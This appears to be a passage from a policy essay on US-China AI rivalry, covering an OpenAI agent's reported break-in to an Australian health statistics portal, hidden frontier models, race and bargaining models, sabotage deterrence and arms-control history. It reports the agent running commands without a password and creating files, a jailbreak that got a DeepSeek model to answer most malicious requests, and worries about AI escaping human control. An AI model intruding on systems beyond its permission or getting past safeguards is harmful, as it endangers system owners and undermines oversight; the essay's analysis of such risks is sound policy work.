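| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

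OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the deputy prime minister said the data was "not particularly sensitive". But Australian agencies had not noticed the break-in themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials, 12 days after the email. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

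Australia, an American ally, blamed the company rather than Washington. A Chinese ministry that found the same traces would have had less reason to. The agent ran commands without a password, obtained a list of files and created a small test file, which is also what a spy might do before an attack. The company had known for about a month and said nothing. It also has contracts with the US military, so officials in Beijing might doubt that it had acted alone. Hostile media could add to the suspicion. *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, described the target, a statistics portal, as the national healthcare system.

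Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, points out that Chinese agents could also cause similar accidents, and China has nearly 1,000 large language models.

A small calculation shows how much one accident could matter. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that Washington would rather cooperate than exploit at 70 per cent. If Washington is cooperative, American AI breaks into a Chinese system only by accident, in 10 per cent of years. If Washington is exploitative, it also hacks on purpose, and the chance of a break-in rises to 50 per cent. After a year with a break-in, Beijing's trust should fall to

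(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 32 per cent

If accidents happen in 40 per cent of years and deliberate hacking is as common as before, an exploitative state is behind a break-in, accidental or deliberate, in 67 per cent of years. A break-in then lowers trust only to 58 per cent, because an innocent explanation is more believable. Another the following year would lower it to 46 per cent. When accidents are frequent, each break-in is less alarming, but repeated ones still erode trust, and a state that hacks on purpose can more plausibly claim it was an accident.

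Promptly disclosing a break-in would help show that it was unintended, since a state that broke in deliberately would seldom report it. This is one reason Thorbecke wants direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information.

### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. A rival government that can test only the public models has to guess how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

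AI capability can rise sharply within a few months. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. According to the ESRB, models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent of the steps on average, while the best models of spring 2026 could complete them all. A government that judged American capability by the models on sale that winter would have badly underestimated the models of the following spring. It might well overestimate American capability the next time because of that surprise.

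American intelligence overestimated the Soviet Union in a similar way. In the late 1950s its analysts feared that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. By then the United States had already expanded its own missile programme. Satellite photographs would help less with AI, because they can show a data centre but not the model inside it.

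Holding back a dangerous model can also look threatening. Anthropic restricted Mythos so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers found them. Beijing cannot easily distinguish this from giving American institutions a head start, or from letting American intelligence agencies keep some of the flaws secret for their own use. The arrangement worried even the EU. The ESRB says that access went mainly to American institutions at first and reached some EU members only later. Anthropic then withdrew access, citing American export controls. The ESRB warns that foreign governments could use access to such models as leverage over Europe.

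Rivals still have some information about each other's AI capabilities. Companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do, employees talk to journalists, and outside institutes publish test results. Governments also spy on AI companies. Secrecy about capabilities is probably most harmful when a government already suspects that a rival is close to a decisive lead.

### Fabricated evidence

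AI also makes it easy to fake a voice, a photograph or a document. In 2025 someone used AI to impersonate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers. The attempt failed. In 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon pushed down American share prices, which recovered within minutes.

A fake recording is unlikely to fool a government for long, because the government can check it against satellite images, intercepted messages and diplomats' reports. A longer-lasting problem may be that a government that breaks an agreement can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and its rival may have to reveal secret sources to prove it is real.

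### What AI does for defenders

AI models that find software flaws for attackers also find them for defenders. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the developers of the Firefox browser fixed six times as many security bugs per month after the announcement of Mythos as before it. The number of critical software flaws reported worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Some of that increase reflects the growth of the software industry, and defenders at least know about the flaws that are reported. Banks also use AI to detect fraud and intrusions, and inspectors could use it to help monitor an agreement between states.

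Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that AI had historically helped defenders but that future models might change this (CNAS, 2025). The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders in the long term. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security controls can contain most of the danger.

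Stronger defences, like early detection of cheating, would also reduce how much rivals need to trust each other, because a state that trusted wrongly would lose less.

Both sides would have to be well defended for this to work. If the United States alone could repair its systems quickly, it would have less to fear from China, but China would have more to fear from the United States. Sharing defensive models with China could correct the imbalance, but it would also give China a tool for finding ways into American systems.

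## Is the AI race zero-sum?

Whether the United States should share defensive AI with China depends partly on whether China's gain would be America's loss. In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the rivals have nothing to bargain over. If the AI race might end in a war or in an AI that nobody controls, it isn't strictly zero-sum, because both countries would lose. People still disagree about how much the winner would gain, and about whether a rival would keep a promise to hold back.

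### The case for getting there first

In July 2026 Donald Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger's GCSP essay). That month he also told CNBC that America was "substantially number one" and needed some guardrails but as few as possible (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). He had not changed his mind by September, when he dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe (Bolt, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, 2026).

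Trump did not explain what the winner would gain, but his government's *AI Action Plan* predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and get broad economic and security benefits. Those benefits are valuable, but they leave plenty for the country that comes second. Chinese companies already make good money in many industries that American companies lead.

In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An American official who promises victory in super intelligence may therefore be talking about chatbots and data centres.

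The winner would take everything only if superintelligence gave it a decisive military advantage. Nuclear weapons now protect weaker states because even a losing state could destroy some of the winner's cities. Superintelligence would have to remove that threat, perhaps by finding every missile submarine or by disabling the systems that order a launch. The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, since a rival that saw it growing could catch up or interfere. If both conditions held, coming second would be like losing a war, and a government might accept large risks to come first.

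Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a different case for staying ahead. It warns that "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and Anthropic expects a continuing contest over who shapes the rules for AI. Anthropic wants the US government to close the gaps in its controls on chip sales to China. It also wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

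Anthropic's most concrete example is its own Mythos model. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the security flaws. Anthropic also fears that AI will let authoritarian governments repress people without needing many human enforcers.

A lead might also make AI safer. Companies that are only weeks ahead of their rivals have reason to release models early and test them less. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

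Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so the controls it recommends would help its business. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its own beliefs. The controls have had mixed results so far. Chinese executives complain that they lack chips, but after several years of controls the best Chinese models were still only months behind. Anthropic attributes this small gap to smuggling, rented data centres abroad and distillation. That may be right, but nobody has yet shown that controls can produce a lead of one or two years.

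The larger difficulty is that Beijing would see a two-year American lead as leaving China exposed, even if it made the United States safer. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for ignoring this security dilemma, in which other states see one state's defensive measures as aggression and respond by arming themselves.

The United States might not have to choose between speed and caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the pace of American AI so little that it is unclear whether they would slow it down or speed it up.

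### How Chinese writers see the contest

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes American policy as a choice between keeping control of the technology and letting China catch up. It notes that the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on a popular ranking in March 2026, though American companies attracted about 23 times as much private investment. According to the paper, Washington worries less about a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI than about China being first to use cheap, open models throughout its economy. If so, each country could lead in a different part of AI.

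A stalled chip sale shows how mistrust can spoil a trade that would benefit both sides. In May 2026 the United States reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. American rules required the seller to give the US government a share of the revenue and to send the chips through the United States for testing, which made China more worried about tampering. Nvidia had not delivered any chips when Fudan's analysis came out in late May. China also had a commercial reason to hesitate, since Chinese chips already made up more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in the country in 2025.

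青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) warned in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The November article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), argues that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival. It also argues that no country can manage such risks alone.

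青原 also blames unnamed countries for reducing trust between the great powers and hindering cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment through repeated export controls and exclusive clubs. The essay suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. These projects might create good working relationships, but a shared flood-warning system would reveal little about the hardest question, which is whether either government would hold back a powerful weapon.

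*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It does not call for slowing down, and it serves China's interest in getting more chips. Still, it would be strange for the Party's main journal to print it if Beijing saw AI only as a prize to win. Trump's position was not purely zero-sum either. Four days later, he said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails".

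### A story that could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race to superintelligence is partly a story told by its participants. On his account, there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build superintelligence as some American companies were, but American companies could still use the fear of China to win public money and avoid regulation.

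Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". It adds that the investor Marc Andreessen had warned of a Chinese victory in an essay against safety regulation. A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, but that interest is a reason to check the evidence about China.

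The evidence has changed since 2025. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI to match humans at most tasks but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. If he is right, China is competing hard, but not necessarily to build superintelligence.

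A false claim that countries are racing can also become true. In an assurance game, each side races if it thinks the other will, and a government that says it must dominate gives its rival good reason to think so. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition has already slowed progress towards international rules for safe AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about what governments say than as reassurance.

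### Why winning might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argues that they make racing reckless. Racing makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But a rival government that understood this advantage would see the American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the United States finished, gambling that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war.

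The United States could avoid that danger in three ways, none of them attractive. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but the huge amounts of electricity, chips and staff it needed would make that difficult. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety work.

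Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the model, but securing the model against theft would give China a stronger reason to attack.

The paper concludes that even if the United States avoids a war and wins the race, its victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave engineers little time to learn how to control it. Even a fully obedient system would be dangerous, because the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China.

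This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants a crash programme to build superintelligence. It doesn't refute Anthropic's case, which assumes a long contest without a finish line, and the paper accepts that America can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The paper also assumes that outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which looks doubtful when companies train their most powerful models in the same data centres they use to serve ordinary customers.

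Citizens would lose if a few officials gained control of everything, but those officials might not see it as a loss. A president or party leader who expected to be one of them could prefer racing even if the country as a whole would be better off holding back.

### Sharing a much larger economy

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that AI could increase the world's wealth so much that sharing it would be worth more than fighting for all of it. Suppose, for example, that two states each own 50 units of wealth and value every doubling of their wealth equally. A contest would leave the winner with 95 units and the loser with 5. Winning adds about 0.9 of a doubling and losing takes away 3.3, so a state should fight only if its chance of winning is above 78 per cent.

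Now suppose AI makes the total 1,000 times larger. Sharing it equally gives each state 50,000 units, which is about ten doublings. Taking nearly all of it adds only one more doubling. If the loser still ends up with 5 units, a state needs a 93 per cent chance of winning to justify the fight.

The higher figure depends on the loser missing out on the growth. If the loser got 5 per cent of the larger economy, or 5,000 units, the required chance would fall back to 78 per cent. Growth also doesn't make a deal more attractive to a government that cares only about being stronger than its rival, as states do in the prisoner's dilemma of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Such a government would reject a deal that made both countries a thousand times richer if its rival's army grew a little faster than its own. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when both states already feel safe from conquest,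 or when an agreement makes them feel safe.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams that can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

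A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that none of n teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The two are equal when

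s = μ / (en)

or s is 1 if that formula gives more than 1. Teams are more careful when capability matters more than risk-taking (a high μ), when they dislike each other less, and when there are fewer of them.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters. The leader wins, but its safety level can be no higher than Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the biggest risks. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

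| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowing about rivals can therefore raise the danger. When enmity and μ are both high, a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The effect can reverse when both are low. A weak team that knows nothing about its rival cuts corners just in case, whereas a team that knows it has a comfortable lead can take fewer risks.

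This is not an argument against inspections, because the teams in the model learn about each other's capability but not their precautions, and they can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to be more careful than they would be in the race, and warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust this needs. Inspectors who confirmed that both sides were keeping to such an agreement would provide information that the model leaves out. But a report that only told each government how close its rival was could do harm.

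The model also partly supports Anthropic's argument. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a bigger lead allows more caution at a given level of enmity. But if chip controls doubled both the lead, from 0.25 to 0.5, and enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level would stay at 0.625. Whether the controls make AI safer therefore depends on how much they increase enmity, which Anthropic does not estimate.

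### Why a falling power might fight

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by making a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country handed over about 80 per cent of what is in dispute, both would avoid the losses of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rational states sometimes fail to reach such deals. One reason is that they hide their strength or bluff about it. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when one of them expects to grow stronger.

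*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. In an example adapted from Powell's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and each period counts 0.9 as much as the one before. The whole future is therefore worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). The first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, but its rival's AI will reduce that to 30 per cent from the next period. The winner of a war gets everything from then on, but the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

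Fighting now is worth (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5.0 to the first state. Fighting later would be worth only (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2.0, or 0.2 per period, so the rival can then keep the peace by offering just 0.2. Even if the first state gets everything in this period, peace is worth

1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8

The first state therefore attacks, even though war leaves it with 5.0 and its rival with 3.0, a total of 8, when peace would have given them 10. The rival could prevent the war by promising the first state a little over 0.44 in every later period, and it would prefer this to fighting. But once the rival was stronger, it could cut that amount to 0.2, and the first state would no longer find it worthwhile to fight. Both sides can foresee this, so the promise is not credible.

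In the example, the rival has all the later bargaining power. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, and the rival accepts the 0.6 per period that it could get by fighting. The declining state then keeps 0.4, so peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6 to it, which is still less than it would get by fighting now. In general, bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the rival's later position is worth 0.9 × 6.0 = 5.4 today, compared with 3.0 if it fights now, so the shift is 2.4, while peace saves only 2.

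A verified freeze on the rival's AI would solve the problem by keeping the odds at 60 to 40. Any division that gave the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 per period would then be better than war for both sides. The freeze can work even if neither state is generous or honest, as long as each can see that the balance of power is not about to change.

Slower progress would help too. If the first state's chance of winning fell by three percentage points per period, it could take everything now and still fight next period on nearly the same terms. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.7 = 5.23, which is more than 5.0. This is one reason Mazarr's forecast matters. If superintelligence arrives in many small steps, rivals have time to adjust their bargains.

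The damage from war matters just as much, and 10 per cent is far too low for a war between nuclear powers. If each side lost 0.6 per period from war, fighting now would be worth nothing to the first state, so it would accept its decline. A frightened government would be more likely to consider a smaller attack, such as a cyberattack on its rival's data centres.

AI could cause two related problems. The first is that a sudden gain in cyberattack ability might give an advantage to whoever strikes first. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of the stakes, patient states can't agree on any deal once striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points and being struck first lowers it by as much. The second problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, as Israel and its neighbours did over the Golan Heights. Advanced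 chips are also a source of power, because a country that sells them to its rival may face a stronger rival in the next negotiation.

The model treats each state as one person, but leaders may gain from a conflict that harms their country. Powell shows that a faction in power might choose war over a deal that is better for the country if victory would help it stay in office. In that case, even a perfectly verified freeze might not satisfy the leaders who have to sign it.

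### Peace through the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that states may restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 they described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival's AI project that came close to giving it control of the world. They could start with cyberattacks to disrupt a model's training, and bomb the data centres if those failed. Since every state would expect this, none would try to rush ahead.

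The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack. A threat of sabotage has to work before the rival finishes building its advanced AI, so the state making the threat needs to know when that will be.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a similar situation. The advantages of this situation are that AI would develop more slowly and the powers would not have to cooperate much. But security at AI companies would need to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and disrupt it. This may be possible while training an advanced model takes many thousands of chips in places that satellites can see. It would be much harder if better methods let developers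 do the same work with fewer chips.

The researchers rate the risk of war as high in this situation and the risks of losing control of AI or of a lasting dictatorship as medium. They rate all three risks as high for an American crash programme. These ratings are judgements, and the institute openly prefers an international halt, but the worry about war is easy to understand because the threat has no clear trigger. A government might strike too early because it misread an ordinary training run, or wait for proof until it was too late. It would also have to judge whether its rival would treat a destroyed data centre as a warning or as the start of a war.

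In the bargaining model, sabotage is a crude way to enforce a freeze. It can stop the balance of power from changing, but it relies on attack rather than inspection, and the first state to use it might start a conflict that endangers more than the other side's computers. Sabotage makes most sense as a background threat that gives both governments a reason to negotiate a safer arrangement.

### Could AI make promises credible?

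A more speculative proposal would use AI to solve the commitment problem. Inside a country, people keep contracts largely because the state can punish those who break them. Rival powers have never had an enforcer they all trusted. Some people think a sufficiently capable and reliable AI could become one.

The powers might train such a system together, inspect each other's models, or share custody of the enforcer so that neither could change it alone. They would give it control of enough weapons to punish anyone who broke the agreed rules. In the worked example, the enforcer would make the rival keep giving the declining state slightly more than 0.44 per period even after the rival had become stronger, so the declining state would no longer have a reason to attack. The American states did something similar when they gave a federal government power over them all, but they were allies who had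 just won a war together.

Leaders could accept the enforcer without fully trusting it if it were better than the alternative, which might be war or permanent defeat. Those who already relied on AI to run their armies and economies might not find an AI enforcer so strange. They could also start with small agreements and extend them if these worked.

The technical obstacles are severe. Engineers cannot yet inspect a model and predict how it will behave in a new situation, and either side might secretly sabotage the joint system during training. An AI strong enough to discipline two superpowers could also overpower them, so the plan requires them to have already solved the control problem that makes the race dangerous.

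Even a perfectly obedient enforcer could do great harm. It would enforce the terms the most powerful governments had agreed on, and they might agree to divide the world at everyone else's expense. An enforcer that never aged or changed could preserve such a settlement for a very long time.

Timing may be the greatest difficulty. Fast progress in AI worsens the commitment problem immediately, but a trustworthy AI enforcer would require much more progress, so the powers would have to get through the most dangerous years without one. An AI that only watched for violations and reported them to both governments would require far less trust than one with weapons, and engineers could probably build it much sooner.

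## What did earlier bargains over dangerous technology achieve?

Rival powers have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, even without a common enforcer, but the results have been very mixed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Many of the lessons are warnings, and Hatz argues that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Treaties on germ weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals add evidence about technologies that private firms or ordinary laboratories can produce.

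### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal worked out how the country might give them up. Their consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. Countries could keep civilian power stations under licence.

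*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the committee tried to solve the commitment problem by having the authority spread its plants evenly among countries. If the agreement broke down and each government seized the plants on its territory, no country would start the new arms race far ahead.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June, toughened it by demanding "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to verify compliance.

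Each proposal put the early risk on the other side. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium first, while America kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that this required the Soviets to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the United States before it could know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

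In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Ten years later the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

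A better plan than Baruch's would probably have failed too. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent inspection bodies. But a scientific adviser had just warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all checks, and in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb. American commanders wanted the bomb to defend Europe. If either side preferred an arms race to joint restraint, no sequence of steps could have produced a deal.

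In 1947 the Soviet Union offered a less ambitious plan. A former adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the plan closely resembled the treaty most of the world accepted two decades later.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from every party to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which gives the text, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep theirs in the meantime. It sets no deadline for disarmament and no way to check progress.

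The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on the spread of weapons is good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining. The treaty was only part of the reason for this record, because American protection also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan to do without their own weapons.

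In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed a large secret nuclear programme. Since 1997, the IAEA has offered a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites, but countries can refuse to sign it.

Disarmament is the main grievance over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but each still has more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. In May 2026 the treaty's 191 members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a statement at their review conference. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told them it was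 wrong to assume that other countries would keep their side of the bargain regardless (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

The conference broke down over Iran. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected to the line and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. In September the IAEA voted to send Iran's case to the Security Council, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. By November Iran's parliament was ready to pass a law on leaving the treaty as soon as the country's leaders decided to, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports. The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

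Other governments could draw opposite conclusions from the bombing of Iran. Iran had accepted inspections, which makes not building nuclear weapons look unsafe. But the IAEA's board had also found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so the case does not show what happens to a country that complies fully.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Each member gives up these weapons mainly in return for the others doing the same. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because its generals saw little use for weapons that might infect their own troops.

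The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Checking compliance would be hard even with inspectors, because the ban depends on purpose, and a laboratory can grow the same bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the work inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

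Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the lack of inspections both let the Soviet Union cheat and left the United States unable to prove that it had ended its own program. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheating and would expose commercial secrets. The convention is still in force without an inspection system.

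### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviets accepted the uneven numbers partly because the deal removed American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes.

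Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other destroy missiles and could visit each other's former bases at short notice. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna in Utah. The Soviets still built a permitted long-range missile at Votkinsk whose first stage resembled a banned missile's, so the Americans installed a scanner to look inside containers leaving the plant. One study in Hatz's review concludes from the treaty that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

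Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and there were no longer any inspections that might have helped settle the dispute. The United States was also unhappy that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles, and withdrew in August 2019.

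New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 nuclear warheads deployed on 700 long-range missiles and bombers. They exchanged data, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two countries could agree to such intrusive checks because they had been practising inspections since the 1980s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that they carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, an earlier treaty on the same kinds of weapons.

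The pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Russia justified the suspension by alleging American violations, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The two countries had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, so it expired in February 2026. Russia has offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, Flatoff and Kimball report, but the United States has not taken up the offer.

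Donald Trump wants a new nuclear arms deal that includes China. China has just over 600 warheads, so it has little reason to accept limits while the United States and Russia have several thousand more. The three leaders' talks in Shenzhen in November produced no breakthrough on warhead numbers.

### The Montreal Protocol

Until the 1980s, refrigerators and spray cans commonly used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, rich countries agreed to cut production first. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and since 1991 a fund has paid them more than $4 billion to help them switch to substitutes. Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out.

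The trade rule made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out but would lose 20 if it could not trade with anyone. It should join once members control half of the market. If the fund pays it 4 to join, members need to control only 30 per cent.

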